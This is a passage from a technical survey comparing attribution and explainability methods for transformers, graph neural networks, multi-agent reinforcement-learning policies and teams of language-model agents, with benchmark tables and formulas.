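Suppose a method gives the five words scores of 0.1, 0.6, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The benchmark's four metrics would rate it as follows:

- **Pointing game** checks whether the subject is among the two highest-scoring tokens. "Dogs" ranks second, so the result is 1.
- **Mean reciprocal rank** is 1 divided by the subject's rank, averaged over sentences. Here it is 0.5.
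- **Relevance mass accuracy** is the subject's share of all the positive scores, or 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375.
- **Per-token accuracy** is the share of tokens with the expected sign, which is positive for the subject and zero or negative for everything else. Only "dogs" and "near" qualify, so the result is 0.4.

The pointing game gave these results, in percent:

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
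|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| CP-LRP | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Plain gradient | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

AttnLRP is clearly the best method on the Llama models, but on GPT-2 it does worse than ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain the reversal, since the models have mostly similar components.

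Part of ALTI-Logit's drop on Llama may come from a special token that marks the start of the text. In the example heatmaps for Llama 3.2 1B, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to both this token and the subject. If the token takes one of the top two places, only one is left for the subject. Leaving the token out of the ranking would test this, but it wouldn't explain why AttnLRP and CP-LRP also change places. Llama's feed-forward blocks multiply two computed quantities, so AttnLRP's product rule applies to more operations there than in GPT-2. But AttnLRP also beats CP-LRP on BERT, whose feed-forward blocks have no such products.

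Results for BERT aren't directly comparable with the others because BERT is given the whole sentence, about 30 tokens on average, while GPT-2 and Llama are given only the part before the verb, about 11 tokens. This difference in length is probably the main reason random scores find the subject so much less often on BERT.

The methods that do best on the pointing game mostly also do best on mean reciprocal rank and relevance mass accuracy, with some exceptions. On GPT-2 small, CP-LRP assigns 37% of the positive relevance to the subject, slightly more than ALTI-Logit's 34%. Per-token accuracy ranks the methods completely differently. Gradient times input has the best score on every model, between 0.50 and 0.61, although random scores get 0.50. Plain gradients get only 0.04 on BERT because their scores are never negative, so every token other than the subject counts as an error. Arras and colleagues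 conclude that the metric should not require the subject and the other words to have opposite signs.

They also found an error in the earlier benchmark on which ALTI-Logit had done well. The benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence as the correct answer, even if that subject belonged to another verb. In "When the storm hit, the boats were", it would have marked "storm" instead of "boats". ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 with those labels to 0.81 with the corrected ones, a larger difference than the 0.17 gap between ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP on the same model. The new labels come from an automatic parser, so they also contain some errors.

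AttnLRP's large lead over CP-LRP on Llama may also be specific to this task. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compared the two on 60 cases where language models failed realistic benchmark questions, and found they performed about equally well. Both gave more weight than plain gradients did to words that stated a constraint, such as "not allowed", and AttnLRP's scores were more concentrated on them.

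### Facts, reading comprehension and film reviews

Jantsch and colleagues tested Layer-wise Target Propagation on input tokens as well as on attention heads and neurons. They ran all the methods themselves, once each, on Llama 3.1 8B. The model completed factual statements, answered questions about a passage and judged film reviews. The test sets token embeddings to zero and uses the same score as their test on components, where higher is better:

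| Method | Facts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Attention, averaged | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
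| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Averaged attention, which needs no backward pass, nearly matches Layer-wise Target Propagation on reading comprehension, and does slightly better when the test removes the top-ranked tokens. The task suits attention well. Jantsch and colleagues kept only questions with answers of one or two words that appear in the passage, so the model can mostly copy the answer, and the attention from the last position probably points to it. Attention does much worse on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words.

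The comparison leaves out CP-LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit, the three best methods on the verb benchmark. Layer-wise Target Propagation's default settings follow almost the same rules as AttnLRP, so AttnLRP would probably do about as well. Some indirect evidence about CP-LRP comes from a further experiment on film reviews, where sending all of an attention head's share through the values, as CP-LRP does, lowered the score from 38.3 to 28.4. But in You and colleagues' tests on BERT, CP-LRP had a slightly better deletion score than AttnLRP on long film reviews.

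The default settings scored 38.3 in that experiment but 30.2 in the main table, for the same model and dataset. Jantsch and colleagues don't explain the difference, so a lead of a few points in the main table is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

They report that the ordering holds on other models, but their results include exceptions. On Llama 2 7B, averaged attention did better on film reviews, 31.9 against 26.3. On Qwen3 4B, DePass did better on facts, 20.5 against 15.8. Layer-wise Target Propagation still had the best total in most comparisons.

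### π-Soft scores on Llama and Mistral

Huang and Chan ran the π-Soft tests, which make every method keep the same expected amount of text, on two sentiment datasets, one of yes/no questions about a passage, and two in which the model writes free text. The averages below come from tests with fixed routing on the two smaller models and with recomputed attention on the largest. Higher is better, NS measures sufficiency and NC measures comprehensiveness:

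| Method | Llama 8B, NS | Llama 8B, NC | Mistral 7B, NS | Mistral 7B, NC | Llama 70B, NS | Llama 70B, NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.569 | 0.516 | 0.542 | 0.609 | **0.619** | 0.416 |
| Plain gradient | 0.575 | 0.516 | **0.553** | 0.644 | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Gradient times input | 0.582 | 0.523 | 0.551 | 0.611 | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.571 | 0.511 | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.601 | 0.366 |
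| DeepLIFT | **0.584** | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.609 | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.574 | **0.532** | 0.533 | 0.609 | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| ReAGent | 0.506 | 0.443 | 0.487 | 0.622 | – | – |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.566 | 0.500 | 0.527 | **0.664** | 0.593 | **0.420** |
| Random scores | 0.482 | 0.466 | 0.476 | 0.602 | 0.510 | 0.377 |

Five different methods have the best scores across the six columns, and a different method scores best on sufficiency for each model. Apart from ReAGent, the methods are much closer to one another on sufficiency than to random scores. So the sufficiency test can separate reasonable methods from random scores, but it gives little reason to choose one reasonable method over another.

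A single dataset can also change which method has the highest average. On short film-review sentences with Mistral, comprehensiveness was 1.03 for random scores, 1.26 for ReAGent and only 0.71 for attention. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM's Mistral average would fall from 0.664 to 0.561, and attention would lead with 0.584.

The results also changed between versions of the paper. One version, titled *Grad-ELLM*, used 3 random samples per target instead of 15 and recomputed attention after each removal. In that version, Grad-ELLM had the best sufficiency on both smaller models, with random scores second on Llama, ahead of every established method. Random scores also had the best comprehensiveness on Mistral.

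Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests, counting how often the model's decision flipped. On full film reviews, attention and Value Zeroing did best for both models. On the yes/no questions, plain gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT did best. With Llama, the average area under the insertion curve on those questions was about 0.10 for these three and about 0.19 for attention (lower is better). In Jantsch and colleagues' reading test, by contrast, plain gradients did worse than random scores and attention came close to first. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B, but it had to choose between "true" and "false" on Huang and Chan's questions and produce words from the passage in Jantsch and colleagues' test.

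### Asking the model for its reasons

A user can also ask a language model which parts of the input mattered, instead of calculating scores. This takes one response and works with any commercial model. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations on a database task in which the model receives two records, such as two camera listings, and predicts whether they describe the same thing.

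The study covered three language models and ten datasets. Each model had to answer yes or no, score every field or word, and suggest an edit that would reverse its answer. The prompts deliberately didn't say how to calculate the scores. When the researchers later asked the models how they had done it, the models' answers were largely inconsistent with one another.

For comparison, Teofili and colleagues used two attribution methods designed for this task. LEMON is a variant of LIME. CERTA looks for a third record that would make the model give the opposite answer, and copies its values into one of the original records until the answer flips. A field's score is the share of flips that involved changing it. If 20 edits flip the answer and 15 of them change the camera's model number, that field scores 0.75.

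Teofili and colleagues found that the models' own explanations were often unstable, weakly faithful and poorly aligned with the changes that reversed an answer. The attribution methods were significantly more trustworthy but required many more calls to the model. The faithfulness test favours methods that work by altering features, because it removes features and measures the effect. But this advantage doesn't explain why the models' own explanations were unstable.

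In Rezaee and colleagues' test on biographies, Gemma's own choice of source sentences did better than every other method, so self-explanations are not always worse. Choosing a few relevant sentences may be easier for a model than scoring every word.

Teofili and colleagues also combined the two approaches in Ellmer, which collects the features that the model lists as most important under three prompts and uses them to guide the search for edits that flip the answer. The explanations were about as good as those from the attribution methods and took as little as a tenth of the resources. The saving depends on the model listing useful features, so Ellmer could miss an influence that the model leaves out.

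### Why the winners change

The model determines which operations an attribution method has to handle. Plain gradients do as well as AttnLRP on BERT base in the pointing game but barely beat random scores on Llama. A result on one model family is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the task and code are the same.

**The way a test removes tokens** can favour one method's definition of importance. In the three-token example, AttnLRP's score of 0.12 for B matches the effect of setting B's embedding to zero but has the opposite sign to the effect of masking B. Jantsch and colleagues test by setting embeddings to zero, and their method multiplies each embedding by a vector that estimates its effect on the output. The test therefore suits their method, although it also suits gradient times input, which does badly. Value Zeroing also matches one of the tests. It leaves attention weights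 unchanged, and it has the best comprehensiveness on Llama 8B when the test leaves them unchanged too.

Different metrics favor different kinds of scores. When a review repeats a complaint, finding it once may be enough for sufficiency, while comprehensiveness requires finding every copy. Huang and Chan use this difference to explain the Llama 70B results, where attention produces concentrated scores and leads on sufficiency, while Grad-ELLM spreads its scores more widely and leads on comprehensiveness.

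Some methods differ only in name. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that gradient times input, attribution patching and integrated gradients with a single step are equivalent, so a result for one may also apply to the others.

### Costs and strengths of each method

The table below gives costs for one output and a prompt of $n$ tokens.

| Method | Cost | Access needed | Conservation | Tests it does well on |
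|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n+1$ forward passes | Output scores | No | Effects of single removals, by definition |
| Sampled Shapley values | About $n$ forward passes per random order | Output scores | Yes | Repeated evidence |
| ContextCite | 32 forward passes in its main tests | Output scores | No | Finding source sentences and planted instructions |
| Value Zeroing | Many forward passes | Internals | No | Deletion on film reviews |
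| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | Gradients | No | Verb subjects on BERT, yes/no questions |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Gradients | No | Yes/no questions |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300 of each | Gradients | Yes, with enough steps | Reading comprehension |
| DeepLIFT | 2 forward, 1 backward | Internals | Yes | Yes/no questions, π-Soft-NS on Llama 8B |
| Averaged attention | 1 forward | Attention weights | No | Reading comprehension with copied answers |
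| ALTI-Logit | 2 forward | Internals | Only with the feed-forward scores included | Verb subjects on GPT-2 |
| CP-LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | Internals | Yes, apart from biases | Agreement with leave-one-out on short texts |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | Internals | Partly, as the softmax absorbs some relevance | Verb subjects on Llama, deletion on Llama 2 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | Internals | Partly, for the same reason | Facts and reading comprehension |
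| Grad-ELLM | 1 forward, 1 backward | Internals | No | π-Soft-NC |
| The model's own explanation | 1 response | Text only | No | Choosing source sentences, on one model |

The losses in the softmax can be large. On 200 factual statements, Jantsch and colleagues measured the gap between the sum of the token scores and the logit. The normalised gap was 0.73 for Layer-wise Target Propagation, 1.01 for gradient times input and 6.59 for plain gradients. If they normalised by dividing by the logit, scoring every token zero would give a gap of 1, so gradient times input gets no closer to the logit than that, and Layer-wise Target Propagation gets only somewhat closer.

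Running times on film reviews with Llama 8B roughly follow the number of passes through the model. Huang and Chan measured 0.31 seconds per review for attention, 0.63 for gradient times input, 0.95 for DeepLIFT and 17.5 for ReAGent. Several methods take less than a second, so a user can run two or three of them and check the tokens on which they disagree by editing the prompt.

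## Attribution in graph networks and multi-agent policies

Some models take a graph as input instead of a text. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule or the robots and radio links of a team. Graph neural networks give each node a vector and update it through message passing. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, divides each layer into three steps:

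1. Each node gets a message from every neighbour, computed from the two nodes' vectors.
2. The node combines the messages in a way that ignores their order, for example by adding them.
3. A small network computes the node's new vector from its old vector and the combined message.

After three layers, a node's vector can contain information from nodes up to three edges away.

Graph attention networks weight the messages with a softmax. Using the notation of an attention head, node $i$ with neighbours $\mathcal{N}(i)$ becomes

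$$h_i' = h_i + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

A transformer uses the same formula but sums over all the tokens. Joshi therefore describes a transformer as message passing on a fully connected graph of tokens, where learned attention sets the weight of each message. In this description, the three-token head is a node that receives messages from A, B and C. Many attribution methods for one kind of network also work for the other.

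Users often want to know something different, though. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out that explaining a graph network means finding which nodes and edges mattered, so the explanation is a subgraph rather than a list of features.

### Scoring the route a message took

A high score for a node doesn't show whether the node matters by itself or because of its connections. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) therefore scores walks. A walk lists the node where a piece of information starts and the node that holds it after each layer. Information can stay at the same node from one layer to the next, because most graph networks connect each node to itself.

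Their method, GNN-LRP, goes backward from the output and chooses one node at each layer. For a common type of graph network, its rule is

$$R_{jKL\dots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, \hat{w}_{jk}}{\sum_{J'} \sum_{j' \in J'} \lambda_{J'K}\, h_{j'}\, \hat{w}_{j'k}}\; R_{kL\dots}, \qquad \hat{w} = w + \gamma \max(0, w)$$

Capital letters stand for nodes and small letters for the neurons inside them, $\lambda_{JK}$ is the weight of the edge from $J$ to $K$, and $h_j$ is an activation. A larger $\gamma$ gives positive weights more influence, much as in LRP's gamma rule. With $\gamma = 0$, the fraction is the same as in LRP's epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$. Ordinary LRP adds up the relevance from all the nodes in the layer above, but GNN-LRP keeps the relevance from each node separate.

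To see the difference, take again the case where C's value of −2 consists of +1 copied from A and −3 from C itself. With attention weights held fixed and $\gamma = 0$, GNN-LRP gives these scores:

| Walk to the output | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Starts at A, stays at A | 2.0 |
| Starts at B, stays at B | 0.3 |
| Starts at A, moves to C | 0.2 |
| Starts at C, stays at C | −0.6 |

Grouping the walks by starting token gives 2.2, 0.3 and −0.6, the same scores as DePass. Removing C from both layers while keeping the attention weights fixed would change the output to 2.3. Adding the other two tokens' scores gives 2.5 instead, because A's score includes the 0.2 that passed through C. Adding only the walks that avoid C gives the correct 2.3. If the head redistributed its attention after C was removed, the output would be 2.875, which neither calculation gives.

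Schnake and colleagues derive walks from a Taylor expansion. A graph network reuses the edge weights in every layer, so its output depends on products of them. In a three-layer network with ReLU activations and no biases, doubling every edge weight multiplies the output by eight. A first-order expansion can't represent such products, but a third-order one splits the output exactly into terms that each involve three edges. Walks also record the order in which information crossed those edges.

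To test the method, Schnake and colleagues added or removed nodes according to each explanation's ranking and tracked the model's output. GNN-LRP had the best or joint best result in 13 of 14 comparisons. The exception was adding words to a sentiment model's input, where GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over the edges, scored 20.23 against GNN-LRP's 20.05.

The walks also showed what some of the models had learned. A graph network that processed sentences as grammatical trees handled "didn't like" correctly, while a model that ignored word order counted "like" as positive. The graph network also treated "Hugh Grant" as evidence for a good review and "Sandra Bullock" as evidence for a bad one. In a model that predicts the energy of molecules, double and triple bonds contributed more than single bonds on average, although its input doesn't include bond types.

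### Adding up walks and finding the best ones

In a fully connected graph of five nodes, a walk through three layers passes through four nodes, each of which can be any of the five, so there are 5⁴ = 625 walks. The original GNN-LRP needs a backward pass for each walk.

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, avoid listing the walks when the goal is to score a subgraph $S$. The subgraph's relevance is the sum over all walks that stay inside it. Many walks share steps, so the method adds before it multiplies, replacing $ab + ac$ with $a(b + c)$:

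$$r^{(l)}_m = \sum_{m' \in S} T^{(l)}_{m m'}\; r^{(l+1)}_{m'}$$

Here $r^{(l)}_m$ is the relevance at node $m$ in layer $l$, and $T$ contains the fractions from the GNN-LRP rule. This is the sum-product algorithm, a standard tool for adding up probabilities along chains of events. For five nodes and three layers, it needs 3 × 5² = 75 steps between nodes. In general, the work grows in proportion to the number of layers instead of exponentially. For a subgraph of five nodes, Xiong and colleagues measured these times:

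| Layers | Listing every walk | Sum-product |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 seconds | 0.004 seconds |
| 5 | 6.1 seconds | 0.006 seconds |
| 7 | 142 seconds | 0.010 seconds |

In the example, the subgraph of A and C has a relevance of 2.0 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 1.6. Separately, A has 2.0 and C has −0.6, which add up to 1.4. The other 0.2 belongs to the pair because its walk includes both.

This definition ignores a walk that leaves the subgraph even once. A variant counts such walks but multiplies their relevance by a factor $\alpha$ for each visit to a node outside the subgraph. Setting $\alpha$ to zero worked best on artificial graphs with random backgrounds, but other values sometimes worked better on molecules and sentences. With the best $\alpha$ for each method, the variant beat the alternatives in 6 of 8 comparisons. A user wouldn't know the best value in advance, so that result is somewhat optimistic.

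*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) finds the most relevant walks by replacing the sum with a maximum, which gives the max-product algorithm. The algorithm keeps only the best continuation toward the output at each node. To find the second-best walk, it groups the remaining walks by where they first depart from the best one and searches each group.

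Negative numbers complicate this, because two negative factors can make a large positive product. The algorithm therefore ranks walks between single neurons by absolute relevance and continues until it has enough positive ones. The search is exact for these walks but only approximate for walks between nodes, because a node contains many neurons and many weak paths between them can add up to one strong walk. With $M$ nodes, $N$ neurons per node and $L$ layers, finding the best walk takes time proportional to $LM^2N^2$.

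Xiong and colleagues tested the node version on simulated epidemics among 1,000 people. A four-layer network predicted who would be infected, and the top five walks included the true chain of infection 94% of the time. Finding the top 25 walks took 1.2 seconds, while they estimated that scoring every walk would take over 3,000 years. The test is valid only if the network relied on the true chain, which is plausible because its accuracy of 82.5% was close to the 83.1% possible with full knowledge of the simulation. However, the approximation has no guaranteed accuracy, and it was poor with $\gamma = 0$.

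Both papers reached arXiv only in May 2026, but Xiong and colleagues had published them at ICML in 2022 and 2023.

### Relevance as a kind of probability

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, extend this approach from graphs to sets of neurons in any layers of a network. They divide all relevance by its total, so that it adds up to 1, and treat the result like a probability that can be negative. For a walk through neurons $n_0, \dots, n_L$,

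$$R(n_0, \dots, n_L) = R(n_L) \prod_{l=1}^{L} R(n_{l-1} \mid n_l)$$

Each factor $R(n_{l-1} \mid n_l)$ is the share of neuron $n_l$'s relevance that goes to neuron $n_{l-1}$ in the layer below. The relevance of any chosen neurons is the sum of the relevance of all walks that pass through them.

Existing methods then differ only in which neurons they fix. Ordinary LRP fixes an input and an output, and concept relevance propagation also fixes a neuron in between. Subgraph relevance restricts several layers to a chosen set of neurons.

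The analogy with probability is limited because the framework assumes that the contributions to each neuron have a positive total. The contributions to C total −2, so A's share would be 1 / (−2) = −0.5, even though the walk from A through C raises the output.

Xiong and colleagues compared joint relevance with the measured interaction between two sets of neurons, $S_1$ and $S_2$:

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S_1}) - f(x_{\setminus S_2}) + f(x_{\setminus S_1 \cup S_2})$$

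The framework's correlation was 0.95 in a small digit classifier, compared with 0.46 for adding up the neurons' separate LRP scores. For clusters of neurons in a larger image network, it was 0.40, compared with 0.34 for removing both sets together and measuring the drop. The framework had an advantage because the alternatives were not designed to isolate interactions, but its lead on clusters was still small.

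They also showed the benefit of normalisation on a network that reads 100 inputs in sequence, of which only the 80th matters. Normalised relevance identified that input, while unnormalised relevance exploded for the earliest inputs. But the LRP setting they chose multiplies total relevance by about 1.5 at every step. A rule that conserves relevance wouldn't have this problem, so the experiment supports conservation more than it supports this framework.

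### Fidelity measures for graphs

Researchers usually test graph explanations by removing edges. If $F$ is the model, $G$ the full graph and $G_S$ the explanation, then

$$\text{Fid}_+ = |F(G) - F(G \setminus G_S)|, \qquad \text{Fid}_- = |F(G) - F(G_S)|, \qquad \text{Fid}_\Delta = \text{Fid}_+ - \text{Fid}_-$$

Positive fidelity, $\text{Fid}_+$, resembles comprehensiveness and should be high. Negative fidelity, $\text{Fid}_-$, resembles sufficiency and should be low. Delta fidelity combines them.

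Removing edges can produce graphs unlike any in the training data. *GInX-Eval* (2023) found that the network could treat explanations of a toxic molecule as more like non-toxic molecules, and that faithfulness scores did not match the results of tests where the right answer was known. In a case study in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023), negative and delta fidelity both gave a better score to a deliberately wrong explanation than to the correct one.

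### Robots that share learned messages

In many multi-agent systems, agents such as robots or game characters learn to send each other vectors. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) reviews systems that use graph networks for this. Each agent is a node, its observations form the node's initial vector, and its policy chooses an action from the updated vector.

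Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested whether graph explainers can identify which messages influenced such a team. They trained simulated teams of three, four and five agents on three tasks:

- **Blind navigation:** each agent must reach its own goal without collisions, but it observes only its own position, velocity and goal.
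- **Blind passage:** the team must get through a narrow gap in a wall and return to its formation on the other side.
- **Blind discovery:** the team must find a landmark, and at least two agents must reach it at the same time.

Every policy had one graph attention layer, and every agent received messages from the whole team, including itself. Kailas and colleagues compared three explainers. GraphMask keeps or drops each edge, and searches for the smallest set of edges that leaves the output nearly unchanged. GNNExplainer gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to preserve as much information about the original output as possible. Attention Explainer reports the attention weights.

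They used the fidelity measures and a fourth measure, unfaithfulness:

$$\text{GEF} = 1 - \exp\big(-\text{KL}\big(F(G)\,\|\,F(G_S)\big)\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy's output distribution changes when only the explanation remains. Unfaithfulness is 0 if nothing changes and approaches 1 as the divergence grows. Each of the four measures is an average over time steps, and each condition had 50 episodes.

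GNNExplainer generally had the highest delta fidelity, followed by Attention Explainer and then GraphMask. GraphMask also tended to be the most unfaithful. Attention Explainer was slightly less unfaithful than GNNExplainer in five of the nine combinations of task and team size, and slightly more unfaithful in the other four. Kailas and colleagues attribute GraphMask's poor results to its all-or-nothing choices, which can't represent an agent with moderate influence.

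### Penalising scattered attention

Kailas and colleagues then retrained the policies with a penalty on the entropy of the attention weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda H(a), \qquad H(a) = -\sum_i a_i \log a_i$$

Entropy is highest when attention is spread equally across the agents and zero when it all goes to one. For the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 it is 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three agents. $\lambda$ was 10 for navigation and 50 for the other tasks.

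With the penalty, Attention Explainer had the best delta fidelity and the lowest unfaithfulness across the tasks. GraphMask's unfaithfulness fell, but its delta fidelity didn't improve, because its negative fidelity improved while its positive fidelity worsened. Results for GNNExplainer were mixed. When navigation policies controlled larger teams than they had trained with, Attention Explainer's lead over GNNExplainer shrank.

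Kailas and colleagues report little or no loss in task performance:

| Task, team size | Success without penalty | Success with penalty | Steps without penalty | Steps with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 48 | 49 |
| Navigation, 4 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 61 | 64 |
| Navigation, 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 201 | 176 |
| Passage, 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 45 | 49 |
| Passage, 4 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 120 | 120 |
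| Passage, 5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 85 | 100 |
| Discovery, 3 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 112 | 145 |
| Discovery, 4 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 95 | 135 |
| Discovery, 5 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 113 | 109 |

Success rates mostly held up or improved. Teams of three and four took longer on average to find the landmark, although times varied widely between episodes. In the passage task, the share of episodes without collisions between agents fell from 0.58 to 0.32 with four agents but rose from 0.30 to 0.69 with three. The penalty therefore seems to change how the agents behave, even when they still succeed.

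Kailas and colleagues' theoretical argument for the penalty is weaker than their experiments. They measure the distance between the attention weights and the complement, in which each weight $a$ becomes $1 - a$, and argue that lower entropy increases this distance. For one agent's weights, the distance is $\sum_i |2a_i - 1|$. With three agents, it is 1 for equal weights, for weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and for weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. It grows only once one weight exceeds one half, so lowering the entropy doesn't always increase it. They acknowledge that the distance is flat near equal attention, and they use entropy partly because it still gives a training signal there.

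### Does the penalty change what is explained?

Attention Explainer works the same way with and without the penalty, so its better scores must come from the policy. The three-token head shows how this can happen. Treat the tokens as three agents' messages, and suppose the test multiplies each message by its weight in the explanation. Concentrating the attention then changes both the output and the fidelity scores:

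| Attention weights | Output | Positive fidelity | Negative fidelity | Delta fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 3.1 | 2.55 | 0.55 | 2.00 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 4.0 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

In the last row, the explanation is perfect, but it explains a head with an output of 4.0 instead of 1.9. This helps a developer who will deploy the retrained policy, because the policy's attention now shows more clearly whose messages it uses. It doesn't help someone investigating why an existing team crashed, since the retrained team may act for different reasons.

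Attention is also easier to trust in these policies than in a deep transformer. With only one round of messages, each message contains only the sender's own observations, so every walk is a single edge. But an attention weight can't show whether a message raised or lowered an output. Because each agent also receives its own message, a policy could reach zero entropy by attending only to that message. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing learned communication by removing, delaying, corrupting or restricting messages. Running these tests on the policies before and after retraining would show whether the penalty had changed which agents influence one another.

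All these explanations also treat each time step separately. If a message makes a robot turn early, which prevents a collision 20 steps later, the message's score measures only its effect on the turn.

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prefer methods that explain a trained model without changing it. They report that researchers have used Shapley values to measure each agent's contribution to a team, compared how much agents' policies differ, and converted policies into simpler, readable models. Others have built agents that predict concepts people understand rather than predict actions directly.

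Because Shapley values can take a lot of computation, Poupart and colleagues suggest designing LRP rules to divide credit among agents. They also suggest using AttnLRP to find the key information in messages between agents that communicate in ordinary language. Both ideas are proposals, not results. The researchers also warn that interpretability metrics often have limited predictive power and that there are no known correct explanations to check them against.

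## Attribution in teams of language-model agents

When robots exchange learned vectors, their policies form one continuous calculation, so gradients or relevance scores can pass from one policy to the next. Language-model agents exchange sampled text, which gradients and relevance scores can't pass through. For example, a reviewing agent might give "approve" a probability of 0.6 and "reject" 0.4, then write "approve", which is all the next agent reads. A tiny change in the reviewer's logits will almost always leave the word unchanged, so the gradient is zero, but occasionally it will switch the word to "reject" and change everything that follows.

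A developer could still run AttnLRP inside each agent and join the scores at the messages, much as CAGE joins scores between sentences. That would show which earlier text supported the messages the agents wrote, but not what they would have written after a different message. This method also needs the models' activations, which aren't available for closed models, and it can't trace scores through tools the agents call, such as a database.

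Older methods for dividing credit among learning agents don't transfer easily to teams of language-model agents. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that many of these methods assume a simple relation between each agent's value and the team's, whereas the effect of a message depends heavily on context. Most researchers therefore remove or replace an agent or a message, run the team again and compare the results.

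### Three choices behind every score

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, argue that an agent's score has a definite meaning only after the researcher has chosen what to do to the agent, which combinations of agents to try it on, and which outcome to measure. Their formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq A \setminus \{i\}} w_i(S)\,\big[v_b(S \cup \{i\}) - v_b(S)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the set of agents and $b$ is the intervention. $v_b(S)$ is the team's average outcome when the agents in $S$ have undergone the intervention and the others are unchanged. $w_i(S)$ is the weight on each $S$. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the empty set, which gives $\phi_i = v_b(\{i\}) - v_b(\varnothing)$. This sign is the opposite of the usual one for leave-one-out, so a negative score means the team did worse without the agent.

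Lu and colleagues compared four interventions on an agent: removing it, asking a language model to imagine its removal, running it on a different model, and giving it an improved prompt. They also compared four ways of weighting the combinations: leave-one-out, Shapley values, Owen values (which respect predefined groups of agents), and Myerson values (which account for which agents can communicate with each other).

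The teams worked on four benchmarks: crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft), office tasks (WorkBench), research questions over a fixed set of about 100,000 documents (BrowseComp-Plus) and programming contest problems (LiveCodeBench). Each team had four or five workers running on GPT-5.4, in one of four layouts:

- Independent workers each attempt the whole task alone, and the team returns the first successful attempt.
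- Decentralised workers share their findings with all the others between rounds.
- Centralised workers communicate only with an orchestrator, an extra agent that assigns subtasks and writes the final answer.
- Hybrid teams have an orchestrator as well as direct links between workers.

The scores came from 100 tasks per benchmark. A separate 200 tasks tested what happened when the researchers acted on the scores.

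### Removing an agent and replacing its model

The orchestrator in these teams can't use the task's tools. It only plans, passes on messages, decides when to stop and writes up the result. Yet when Lu and colleagues removed agents, the orchestrator had the most negative Shapley value in every centralised and hybrid team, between −0.16 and −0.34. Without it, a team designed around an orchestrator has no agent to assign the work or assemble the answer. Some researchers assign a score of zero to any team that can't run. The orchestrator's removal score therefore mainly measures whether the system runs at all, and is weak evidence of how well the orchestrator plans.

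Model replacement changes only the model an agent runs on and keeps the agent's role, prompt, tools and links. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, replaced the orchestrator's original model, the scores were between −0.04 and +0.03. The teams needed an orchestrator, but which of the two models it ran on made little difference.

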